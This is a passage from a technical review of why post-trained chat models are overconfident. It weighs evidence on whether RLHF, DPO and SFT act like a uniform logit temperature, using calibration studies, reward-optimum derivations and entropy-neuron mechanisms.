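In Huang and colleagues' counts, removing the template eliminated about half of the added near-certain errors for Mistral and most of them for the other two models. This doesn't support their conclusion that changes to the weights account for most of the increase. The weights do matter, though, because even without the template all three models made at least four times as many near-certain errors as their base models.

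The control is imperfect because the bare prompt contained only the question and a cue for the answer, while the base models' prompt also included an instruction and examples. Examples tend to make a model more confident by showing what form the answer should take. Leaving them out may therefore have lowered the chat models' confidence and hidden part of the effect of training.

Huang and colleagues also measured the entropy and logit margin at the first token of the answer in two series of models at successive stages of post-training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average margin grew from 1.26 in the base model to 1.47 after SFT, 1.78 after DPO and 2.02 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, while entropy fell at every stage. Multiplying the base model's logits by α ≈ 1.6 would produce the same overall increase in the average margin. In a separate experiment, further rounds of DPO mostly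 increased confident errors.

For Mistral-7B, SFT reduced entropy from 3.15 to 1.98 and the average margin from 1.59 to 1.47. No single scale factor α could reduce both on the same text, because an α above 1 increases every margin and an α below 1 increases the entropy. SFT seems to have removed probability from the less likely tokens without widening the gap between the top two. The margin grew only after DPO, to 3.85. Differences in the prompts may again partly explain these results, especially since the SFT model answered in longer sentences.

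### The same prompt for both models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, avoided the mismatch by giving six base models and their chat versions the same plain prompt for multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They then ran the chat versions again with their chat templates. They computed ECE over all four options, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

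| Model | Accuracy on the plain prompt, base → chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat with plain prompt | ECE, chat with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 68.8% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 78.6% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 82.1% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 57.0% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
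| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.4% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

All six chat models were worse calibrated than their base models, even without the template. On average, training added 0.131 to the ECE and the template added another 0.027. Training therefore accounted for more than four fifths of the increase, a much larger share than in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice question already fixes the form of the answer, which leaves less for a template to change.

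Accuracy rose in every row on identical prompts, so the most likely letter must have changed on some questions. This rules out a strict scale shift, even for the answer letters alone. For Gemma 3 4B, the top letter changed on at least 7% of questions. For Qwen3 30B, the minimum is under 1% while ECE nearly tripled, roughly as expected if training had mostly rescaled the letters' logits. But the true share of changed answers could be much higher, because changes from right to wrong can offset changes from wrong to right in the accuracy figure.

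### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a chat model's confidence depends on who gave the answer. They showed each model a question and a proposed answer, with the answer placed either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier reply, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to "true", as a percentage it wrote, and as a phrase it chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high".

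Confidence was higher when an answer appeared in the model's own reply than when it was presented as the user's, by an average of 0.16 with the first method, 0.18 with the second and 0.27 with the third. ECE was also higher, by an average of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26, although the answers and their accuracy were the same. Presenting the model's answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence.

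This is strong evidence against uniform overconfidence. If a model is more confident in the same answers when they are its own than when they appear in the user's message, no single temperature can calibrate it in both settings. A temperature fitted to answers in the user's message would leave the model overconfident about its own.

A chat model's higher confidence in its own answers is weaker evidence against a scale shift, because scaling the logits could widen a gap that the base model already has. Suppose a base model gives "true" a probability of 0.54 when the answer comes from someone else and 0.61 when it comes from the speaker, perhaps because people who state an answer usually stand by it. Multiplying the logits by α = 2.5 raises these to 0.60 and 0.75, so the gap grows from 7 points to about 15 without any special treatment of the model's own answers. Testing this would require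 running the base model on both versions of the conversation, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not do in this experiment.

### Whether confidence still separates right from wrong

If post-training had only rescaled the logits, a chat model's confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as the base model's. Early evidence suggests that it separates them less well. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared Llama-2-70B with its chat version in *Just Ask for Calibration* and found that RLHF generally worsened both ECE and AUC.

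Their AUC is the average of the model's accuracy on its most confident 1% of answers, 2%, and so on up to 100%, which makes it a different metric from AUROC. If confidence carries no information, this average equals the model's overall accuracy. A less accurate model can therefore have a lower AUC even if its confidence is just as informative, so the fall in AUC doesn't prove that RLHF damaged discrimination.

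Tian and colleagues also fitted temperatures, which helped the Llama chat model only a little. ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.124 on TriviaQA, from 0.266 to 0.189 on SciQ (a set of science questions), and from 0.405 to 0.361 on TruthfulQA. This is only weak evidence against a scale shift, because the researchers estimated each confidence from ten sampled answers. When all ten agree, the estimate is exactly 1, and no temperature can lower it because 1 raised to any power is still 1. Temperature scaling on the logits might have reduced ECE much more.

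The same difficulty affects a more dramatic result from Huang and colleagues, who tested semantic entropy. This measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, and it should be higher when the model is likely to be wrong. They report that it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for chat models, which is barely better than chance. They sampled ten answers at a temperature of 0.7, and 68.4% of the confident errors were repeated unchanged across samples.

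The 0.78 and the 0.51 may not be comparable. The closest figures to 0.51 in the appendix, 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen, cover only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, so the 0.51 seems to cover only those answers too. Any measure of confidence does worse when all the answers tested are confident. If the 0.78 also includes the base models' uncertain answers, some of the drop from 0.78 to 0.51 comes from which answers were tested.

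Sampling can also hide differences in the probabilities. Suppose a chat model gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.96 to every wrong one, with the remaining probability on one alternative. Ten samples often fail to separate the two groups, even though the probabilities separate them perfectly.

| Sampling temperature | All ten samples agree, right answers | All ten samples agree, wrong answers | AUROC from ten samples |
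|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99% | 90% | 0.54 |
| 1.0 | 90% | 66% | 0.62 |
| 2.5 | 23% | 8% | 0.68 |

At a temperature of 0.7, the chat model gives ten identical answers to nearly every question, and the AUROC is close to chance. Raising the temperature makes the wrong answers vary more than the right ones. If post-training had multiplied the logits by 2.5, sampling the chat model at 0.7 would be like sampling the base model at 0.28, and the chat model would need a temperature of 1.75 to match the base model at 0.7.

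Huang and colleagues tried higher temperatures, but their published AUROC values stop at 1.0. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the AUROC for agreement between samples only from 0.535 to 0.548 for Mistral and from 0.516 to 0.525 for Qwen. They argue that the extra variety is just noise, since Mistral produced the correct answer in only 12.4% of samples at 1.0. That isn't a good objection here, because disagreement between samples can reveal an error even if none of them is right.

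Among the same near-certain answers, the probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.661 for Mistral and 0.723 for Qwen, and the entropy of the model's output had slightly higher AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732. So the chat models' logits still contained information that ten samples at temperature 0.7 did not capture. A higher temperature could probably recover some of it, but the small gains suggest that it would not raise the AUROC much above 0.7 for these answers.

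It is still an open question whether that is worse than the base models. Answering it would require comparing the AUROC of the token probabilities for each chat model and its base model, using the same questions and prompt and including low-confidence answers. The calculation needs no sampling, so it would avoid the invalid text that chat models often produce at high temperatures.

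## How training could sharpen a model, uniformly or unevenly

Comparisons of chat models with their base models show that post-training doesn't multiply every logit by the same factor, but they don't explain why confidence rises or why a single temperature often removes most of the excess confidence. The objectives used in post-training help explain both. Some rewards would sharpen a model almost exactly as a lower temperature does, while others would reverse its ranking of some outputs.

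### The optimum of RLHF

In RLHF, a scoring model gives each response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y). Developers usually also penalize the chat model for drifting away from a reference model, typically the same model as it was after SFT. Training then maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

over responses sampled from π, the model in training. Here π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

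−β · ln(π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)])

and the average of this is highest when π is proportional to the expression in square brackets. The optimum is therefore

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, it follows that

ln(π*(y) / π*(y′)) = ln(π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)) + (r(y) − r(y′)) / β.

So training adds something to the log-odds, whereas a change of temperature multiplies them. The two have the same effect only if the difference in reward is always proportional to the reference model's log-odds. That requires a reward of the form

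r(x, y) = c · ln π_ref(y|x) + k(x)

where k(x) can vary between prompts but not between responses to one prompt. Substituting this into the optimum gives π* ∝ π_ref^(1 + c/β), so the scale factor is α = 1 + c/β, at least for whole responses.

### Rewards that act like a temperature

Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of 2.5, which corresponds to c/β = 1.5. Developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). With β = 0.1, a c of only 0.15 gives that ratio.

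That is a very slight preference for likely text. In the standard model of human preferences, the difference in reward between two responses equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If the reference model assigns two responses probabilities of 80% and 20%, c = 0.15 means raters prefer the more likely one 55% of the time.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters do favour likely text. They took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the response that was more probable under a base model. The estimated c was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

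With β = 0.1, c = 0.57 would give a power of 6.7, which is much too high to match most of the fitted temperatures. But Zhang and colleagues estimated c from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If raters respond to the average, the power for responses of n tokens is 1 + c/(βn). The power is then 6.7 for one-token answers and 1.06 for 100-token answers, so the same preference would sharpen short answers much more than long ones.

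The argument also assumes that the responses are equally good in other respects. This is reasonable for jokes and stories, but on a factual question a right answer should receive a higher reward than a wrong one.

Rewarding correct answers can nevertheless have nearly the same effect as a temperature change. Suppose the reference model is calibrated and gives two options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 on many questions that it can't tell apart. If a right answer earns one point, the first option earns 0.8 on average and the second 0.2. The optimum raises the first option's log-odds by 0.6/β, the difference in average reward divided by β. The table uses β = 1/3.

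| Reference model's confidence | Optimum for the correctness reward | Exact power of 2.5 | Optimum after dividing its logits by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.91 |

A single temperature recovers the first two confidences almost exactly and leaves the third 4 or 5 points too low. The calibration curve would look repaired even though training didn't multiply the logits by one number, because the change was close to that over the range where most uncertain answers lie.

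I chose β = 1/3 to match a temperature of 2.5.

With β = 0.1, the factor would be about 6 for an evenly matched pair of options. Without a penalty, the optimum is complete certainty, and the model's final confidence depends on when training stops.

Temperature scaling can also calibrate a model without restoring the reference model's probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives two responses 50% each and 80% of raters prefer the first. With β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds by 4^10, so the model gives the first response 99.9999% of the time, as Slocum and colleagues calculate. T = 10 turns this into 80–20, which matches the raters' split. No finite temperature could restore the original 50–50, but the 80–20 model is perfectly calibrated if the raters' majorities are right as often as their size suggests, so that 80% majorities are right 80% of the time.

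### Rewards that act like a bonus

If the scoring model gives a fixed bonus b to any response in a certain style, such as one that opens politely, the optimum adds b/β to the log-odds of a styled response against a plain one. With b/β = 2, a styled response that had a probability of 0.20, against 0.80 for the plain one, rises to about 0.65. No temperature can produce this change, because it reverses which response is more probable, and temperature scaling preserves that order.

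| Styled response in the reference model | After the bonus | After a power of 2.5 | Factor by which the bonus changed the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.03 | Negative, because the order reversed |
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 5.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1.7 |

At 0.80 the bonus and the power give nearly the same result, so a test at that level couldn't distinguish them. The difference is clear when we plot the new log-odds against the old ones across all levels. The power gives a line through the origin with a slope of 2.5, while the bonus gives a line with a slope of 1, shifted up by 2. The bonus doesn't change the odds between two responses that both have the style.

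A weak preference is enough to produce a bonus of this size. With β = 0.1, b/β = 2 means 55% of raters prefer the style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that preference models rely too much on surface features such as verbosity, and traces this to their training data. Bonuses for style would also fit the finding that the tokens on which chat and base models differ most are often stylistic.

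Some reward models give a bonus for confident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set where one response is known to be better, and added a line stating either high confidence (7 to 10 on a 0-to-10 scale) or low confidence (0 to 3), regardless of quality. They tested ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chat model whose probabilities can serve as rewards.

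| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same good response, high or low confidence: prefers high | 97% | 60% |
| Same bad response, high or low confidence: prefers high | 87% | 59% |
| Good or bad response, no confidence stated: prefers bad | 8% | 25% |
| Good response with low confidence or bad with high: prefers bad | 59% | 36% |

ArmoRM usually scored the better response higher, but a single line about confidence reversed its preference in more than half of all pairs. The preference for high confidence was nearly as strong for bad responses as for good ones, so it worked much like a fixed bonus.

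This explains why a model might learn to write "Confidence: 9" whatever it knows. Leng and colleagues studied stated confidence and not logits, so their work doesn't explain why the same model gives the letter B a probability of 0.99. For Llama3-8B on grade-school mathematics, retraining the reward model to prefer high confidence only for good responses lowered the error in stated confidence by 6.44 points compared with ordinary RLHF and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

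### Whole responses and single tokens

Even a reward that produces an exact power of the reference model applies that power to the probabilities of whole responses. This isn't the same as multiplying the logits at each token, as the earlier example of two openings showed. The difference is clearest if openings A and B each start with probability 0.5, and A has one continuation while B has ten equally likely ones.

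Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives 0.25 for A's single response and 10 × 0.05² = 0.025 for B's ten responses combined, so A's share rises from 0.5 to about 0.91 after renormalizing. Per-token temperature scaling leaves the opening at 50–50 at any temperature, because the two opening tokens have equal logits.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two kinds of sharpening differ and call their equivalence a common misconception. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that one equals the other multiplied by a correction factor. The probability of the next token under a whole-response power is proportional to

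p(token)^α × Σ p(continuation | token)^α

where the sum runs over all possible continuations. The first part is ordinary per-token sharpening. The second is 1 for A and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for B, which is why A ends up ten times as likely. In general, it favours tokens that lead to predictable text.

In the earlier example, where the openings started at 60% and 40%, squaring the probabilities of whole responses reversed the openings' order. So the rank changes between chat and base models rule out one factor for all logits, but not one power for all response probabilities. Such a power may also help explain why chat models prefer stock openings, since these tend to have predictable continuations.

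Sharpening whole responses by a uniform power is equivalent to scaling the logits uniformly when every answer is a single token, because there are no continuations to sum over. Many calibration tests use this format, so a uniform power over whole responses could look like a uniform logit scale on multiple-choice questions and nowhere else. But developers usually train on longer responses, so theory doesn't guarantee that the same power will apply to single-letter answers.

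Slocum and colleagues use the distinction to change the training objective. The KL penalty combines two terms, one that keeps responses likely under the reference model and one that keeps them varied. Giving the second term more weight makes the optimum equal to the usual one raised to a power below 1. This works like a temperature for whole responses, which they call a global temperature.

They first trained Mistral-7B with SFT, then applied either DPO or their own method. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, DPO made calibration significantly worse than after SFT. Training at higher global temperatures reduced calibration error, eventually below its level after SFT, with accuracy similar to DPO's. These answers were single letters, so an ordinary temperature might have worked as well.

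In longer text, many two-sentence stories sampled from a DPO model at an ordinary temperature of 1.4 contained non-words, while the researchers' own method at a global temperature of 2 increased variety with much less damage. If DPO had multiplied every logit by 2.5, sampling at 1.4 would have been like sampling the model before DPO at 0.56, which should produce fluent text. The non-words suggest that, at many tokens, DPO had increased the logit scale by a factor of less than 1.4 or not at all.

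### Do trained models resemble a power of their base?

Several researchers have suggested that reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of responses that were already likely under the base model. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studies the purest case, where the reward is the base model's own log-probability. This is the temperature-like reward with c = 1, so the optimum is the base model's distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most likely response. In the paper's experiments, generating 50 responses and keeping the most probable one often outperformed greedy decoding.

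Karan and Du tried to sample from the base model's distribution raised to a power, without training. Their method generates part of a response, regenerates it from a random position, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable the two versions are. It nearly matched reinforcement learning with GRPO on a set of mathematics problems and outperformed it on programming problems.

This shows that sampling from a power of the base model's distribution can be about as accurate as a trained model, but not that the two distributions are the same. The results suggest that they differ, because GRPO made repeated attempts at the same problem less varied, while power sampling largely avoided this. A smaller power might explain the extra variety, but it would also have to explain the similar accuracy.

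In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) fine-tuned base models to match the power distribution directly. Their models came much closer to it than existing samplers do, but the gains were noisy and appeared only for certain models and tasks. They conclude that existing samplers work because they pick out likely responses, not because they reproduce the power distribution. Similar benchmark scores from power sampling and reinforcement learning are therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning raises a model's distribution to a fixed power.

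### Why DPO keeps widening margins

The DPO loss for one pair of responses is −ln σ(βΔ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and Δ is the amount by which training has increased the log-odds of the preferred response against the rejected one. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is

−β · σ(−βΔ)

which is negative for every finite Δ. Widening the gap always lowers the loss, however wide it already is. The pressure does weaken: with β = 0.1, the slope is −0.05 at Δ = 0, about −0.012 at Δ = 20 and −0.0007 at Δ = 50.

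Disagreement between raters would stop this growth. If 80% of the votes recorded for a pair favored the first response, the loss would be lowest at βΔ = ln 4. But a dataset that contains each pair only once makes every preference look unanimous.

Huang and colleagues compared base and chat models and found many more confident errors after post-training. They use the slope to argue that DPO drives the logit margin towards infinity on facts the model doesn't know. The slope alone doesn't prove this, because Δ compares two complete responses and can grow when the rejected response becomes less likely, even if the gap between the top two tokens doesn't change. The loss also doesn't require all logits to grow by the same factor. In their own experiments, Qwen3-8B's margin stayed at about 2.20 with DPO.

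It did produce steady growth in Mistral-7B, which was trained for ten epochs, or passes through the data. The test used the same 22,267 factual questions as the comparison of base and chat models.

| Epoch | Average logit margin | ECE | Accuracy | Near-certain wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.61 | 0.282 | 47.6% | 1,630 |
| 3 | 3.92 | 0.324 | 46.8% | 1,890 |
| 5 | 4.12 | 0.354 | 45.8% | 2,045 |
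| 8 | 4.38 | 0.391 | 43.8% | 2,409 |
| 10 | 4.51 | 0.410 | 42.9% | 2,137 |

If training kept multiplying the logits, we would expect the margin and ECE to grow, as they did, but we wouldn't expect accuracy to fall. The models answered greedily, so a pure change of scale couldn't have changed any answer. Accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points, so at least about 1,000 answers went from right to wrong.

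The last column also contradicts a uniform increase in scale. Such an increase would make every top token more probable, so the number of near-certain errors could not fall. Between epochs 8 and 10 it fell by 272, while the average margin continued to grow.

The drop in accuracy also accounts for part of the rise in ECE. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. In that case, average confidence rose from about 0.76 to 0.84, which accounts for 63% of the increase in ECE, and the other 37% comes from the drop in accuracy.

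Huang and colleagues also tested a version of DPO that stops rewarding a wider margin once it reaches a ceiling, which is lower where the reference model is less certain. After ten epochs, accuracy was still 47.6% and the average margin was 3.77, only 5% higher than after the first epoch, but ECE had risen from 0.279 to 0.363. By the same calculation, average confidence was 0.84, as high as with ordinary DPO, so the ceiling seems to have improved ECE relative to ordinary DPO entirely by preserving accuracy.

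A 5% increase in scale can't explain that rise in confidence, because going from 0.76 to 0.84 on two-option questions would take an increase by a factor of about 1.5. The margin may cover only the first token of each answer, whereas confidence averages over all the tokens, so most of the change could have come from later tokens. Even if the margin covers every token, one average margin doesn't describe how the model's confidence changed.

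Training for ten epochs is also a deliberate stress test. In a separate experiment on a Llama-3.1 model after SFT, ordinary DPO raised the margin only from 1.77 to 1.86 and the number of near-certain errors from 102 to 132.

### Supervised fine-tuning changes margins unevenly

SFT has a different objective, but it doesn't naturally multiply all logits by one factor either. At each position, cross-entropy raises the correct token's logit and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. If the correct token has probability 0.6 and two others have 0.3 and 0.1, a training step of size 1 applied directly to the logits changes them by +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1.

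The log-odds of the first token against the second rise from 0.69 to 1.39, while those of the second against the third fall from 1.10 to 0.90. A scale shift with α above 1 would have increased both by the same factor. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, derive this shrinkage in general and note that in a real network, where all tokens share the same weights, the margins between incorrect tokens can shrink or grow.

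After ordinary SFT on general conversations, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 28.0% of a set of mathematics problems on the first attempt, down from 48.1%. When training also penalized shrinking the margins between the most likely incorrect tokens, it solved 54.6%. This doesn't prove that shrinking margins caused the whole loss, but it suggests that uneven changes during SFT can affect problem-solving as well as calibration.

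### When calibration costs no accuracy

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute overconfidence on multiple-choice questions to preference collapse, in which training on pairs of responses makes a model favour one response more strongly than people do. They argue that this preference carries over to lettered options, so the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

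They then ask when a model can become calibrated without losing accuracy. Their target is the most accurate model that has zero calibration error, given the current state of the technology. If its accuracy is a*, they define two regimes:

- **Calibratable.** A model with accuracy a below a* can reach zero error without becoming less accurate. For a suitably trained model, the error is at most 2(a* − a).
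- **Non-calibratable.** A model with accuracy above a* must have some calibration error, because a* is by definition the highest accuracy possible without any. The corresponding upper limit is 2(a − a*).

For example, if a* is 60%, a suitably trained model with 50% accuracy has a calibration error between 0 and 20 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues find that chat models are typically in the calibratable regime. Fine-tuning them on questions from the relevant subject reduced ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%. Further fine-tuning for accuracy moved them out of that regime, and they then had to trade accuracy against calibration.

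Whether a model can be calibrated depends on which corrections are allowed. If a model is equally confident in every answer, temperature scaling can match that confidence to its accuracy, provided the accuracy is above chance. The non-calibratable regime is therefore a limit of one kind of training, not of calibration after training.

Calling a model calibratable is therefore a much weaker claim than calling it a rescaled base model, since it means only that some change to the model can remove the error, even if no single temperature can. The fine-tuning also greatly reduced overconfidence in wrong answers while slightly increasing confidence in right ones, which a temperature can't do. Some of that improvement may come from new knowledge of the subject, which would help even if post-training had originally caused a pure scale shift.

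### Raising a reasoning model to its base model's entropy

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing directly whether changing the temperature can undo the effects of reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

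The trained model did better with one attempt, but the base model overtook it when both had many attempts. On the AIME 2024 competition, the trained model solved 19 of 30 problems at least once, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. Reduced variety could explain this, because a model that keeps repeating the same approach gains little from extra attempts.

To test that explanation, Yue and colleagues sampled the base model at T = 0.6 and raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs had about the same entropy. On AMC23, another competition, this took T = 0.9, which increased the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. If training had multiplied every logit by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, the two models would have had identical distributions at these temperatures, and so the same pass@k. The higher temperature helped slightly, but the trained model still solved fewer problems than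 the base model.

A strict scale shift cannot explain this result at any other temperature, because identical distributions would also have the same entropy. The result comes from one pair of models, but it uses the full written solutions that reinforcement learning changes rather than single answer letters.

This doesn't rule out that training raised the probabilities of whole responses to a power, since a per-token temperature wouldn't undo that. Another of their experiments fits that possibility: the base model gave the trained model's solutions about the same probability per token as the more likely of its own solutions. But the experiment covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model. It also shows only that training favoured likely solutions, not that it raised all their probabilities to the same power.

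## Where in the network a change of scale could arise

Post-training usually adjusts every weight in a model, so we can't tell from the training objectives where the extra confidence comes from. But the model computes its logits in one short final step, and only a few changes in or before that step could enlarge them. Some would multiply all the logits by the same factor whatever the preceding text, while others would use a factor that varies with the text or would only resemble a change of scale.

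### The last step before the logits

In most current language models, the last step is

z = W_U (γ ⊙ x / rms(x))

where x is the internal vector that the last layer produces, with 4,096 entries in a typical 7-billion-parameter model. The model first divides x by its root mean square, rms(x), which is the square root of the average squared entry. It then multiplies each entry by its own learned gain in γ (the symbol ⊙ means entry by entry). The unembedding matrix W_U has one row per token, and a token's logit is the sum of the products of that row's entries with the vector's.

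After the division, the vector always has the same length, √4,096 = 64. If post-training only doubled x, the logits wouldn't change. To make the logits larger, post-training has to change the weights in the last step or the direction of x.

| Change | Are all logits after a given text multiplied by one factor? | Is that factor the same for every text? |
|---|---|---|
| All of γ grows by one factor | Yes | Yes |
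| All of W_U grows by one factor | Yes | Yes |
| Less of x lies in directions that W_U barely reads | Nearly | Usually not |
| Late layers push x towards the leading token | No | No |

Multiplying γ by α has exactly the same effect as multiplying W_U by α, since

W_U (αγ ⊙ x / rms(x)) = (αW_U)(γ ⊙ x / rms(x)) = αz.

The two changes would give the same probabilities for every prompt, so you could distinguish them only by inspecting the weights. Dividing γ by 2.5 has the same effect as running the model at T = 2.5, so a developer could build a fitted temperature into the weights.

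GPT-2 and some other older models normalize with LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average entry of x and adds a learned bias after the gain, so scaling the logits through γ would require scaling the bias too. Some smaller models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to compute logits. Enlarging that matrix would also change x, so in those models only γ can rescale the logits alone.

### Entropy neurons

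A model can also change the scale of its logits without changing any weights. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how certain neurons in the last layer do this. Each neuron is a unit in the layer's feed-forward part. When active, it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to x.

For most neurons, this vector raises the logits of some tokens and lowers others. An entropy neuron's vector lies almost entirely in directions that W_U barely reads. In GPT-2 Small, x has 768 dimensions, and Stolfo and colleagues found that W_U shrinks about a dozen directions almost to nothing. An entropy neuron lowers the model's confidence as follows:

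1. The neuron becomes more active and adds length to x in the unread directions.
2. The part of x that W_U does read stays the same, but rms(x) grows.
3. The normalization divides all of x by this larger number, so the readable part shrinks.
4. All the logits shrink by nearly the same factor, as they would at a higher temperature.

Entropy neurons can scale the logits by a different factor at each token position, so they resemble a built-in version of the added network that predicts a temperature for each token.

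To test this explanation, the researchers fixed a neuron's activation at its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the measurement with the normalization's divisor frozen at its original value. An ordinary neuron should have about the same effect either way, because it acts on the logits directly. An entropy neuron should lose most of its effect when the divisor is frozen.

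On 25,600 tokens of web text, six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small showed a large difference between the two versions, while 100 randomly chosen neurons showed no significant difference. About 80% of the effect depended on the divisor for the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama-2-7B and Phi-2. Only 30–40% did in Pythia and Gemma models, so those neurons also changed the logits in ways that a temperature can't.

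One neuron in GPT-2 Small is especially active when the text repeats itself. The model can then predict the next token by copying, and it becomes very confident. Holding this neuron down to its average before the repetition reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70% on a repeated 100-token passage and by up to 20% on naturally occurring repetitions. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

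These effects are big enough to matter for chat models. If successive probabilities have a constant ratio, as in the branching-factor estimate, lowering the entropy from 1 to 0.3 requires multiplying the logits by about 2.4, which is close to the temperature of 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues used. Lowering it from 1 to 0.8 requires a factor of about 1.25. If post-training made entropy neurons less active, the model would become more confident without any change to γ or W_U.

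### How much unread length it takes

Let a be the length of the part of x that W_U reads, and b the length of the part it doesn't. (For this purpose, γ counts as part of W_U.) The two parts are at right angles, so the total length is √(a² + b²). Since the normalization fixes the total, the unread part multiplies the logits by

a / √(a² + b²)

compared with what they would be without it. Removing the unread part completely would therefore multiply them by √(1 + b²/a²). For that to equal 2.5, b² must be 5.25a².

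| Unread share of the squared length | Factor if post-training removed it all |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.12 |
| 50% | 1.41 |
| 75% | 2.0 |
| 84% | 2.5 |

For an overall factor of 2.5, the base model would have to keep 84% of its squared length in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits, and all of that length would have to be removed. If GPT-2 Small spread its squared length evenly over all 768 dimensions, a dozen such directions would hold only 1.6%, and removing that share would change the logits by less than 1%. Entropy neurons concentrate length in those directions, but 84% would still be an extreme concentration. Even from that starting share, halving the length in those directions instead of removing it would give a factor of only 1.6.

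The factor would also vary with the text. If the unread share is 84% after one text and 50% after another, removing it multiplies the logits by 2.5 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. Token ranks would barely change, but the two texts would need different temperatures. A strict scale shift could come from this source only if the factor were the same after every text, which seems unlikely for neurons that respond to particular situations such as repetition.

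### Neurons that follow token frequency

Not every neuron that regulates confidence acts like a temperature. Stolfo and colleagues also describe token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how often the token occurs in ordinary text. If f_i is the frequency of token i and c is the strength of the effect, the new probabilities are

p_i(new) ∝ p_i(old) · f_i^c.

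A temperature would instead raise p_i itself to a power. Suppose a rare token has probability 0.6 and a token that is 100 times as common has 0.4. With c = 0.2, the common token's odds grow by a factor of 100^0.2 ≈ 2.5, and its probability rises to 0.63. The common token is now the more likely of the two, and no temperature can restore the original order.

In Pythia 410M, predictions tend to be closer to the overall token frequencies when the model is less certain. One of the strongest neurons that lower confidence suppresses common tokens, although one would expect it to favour them. The model already predicts common tokens too often, so suppressing them brings its output closer to the real frequencies.

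If post-training changed the activity of these neurons, average confidence could rise or fall much as it does when the scale changes. Log-odds would distinguish the two cases, because the change in log-odds between two tokens would depend on the tokens' frequencies and not on their original log-odds. Even multiple-choice letters could be affected unevenly, because "A" is also a common English word.

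### GPT-2 without normalization

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the step that entropy neurons depend on. They replaced the divisors in GPT-2's normalization steps with constants, one at a time, and fine-tuned the model on web text so it could adjust. Adding length in the unread directions should then have no effect, because the divisor no longer depends on it.

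Fixing the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average activations changed the original model's loss. In the model without normalization, doing so had no effect, although the same three neurons still ranked highest by their weights.

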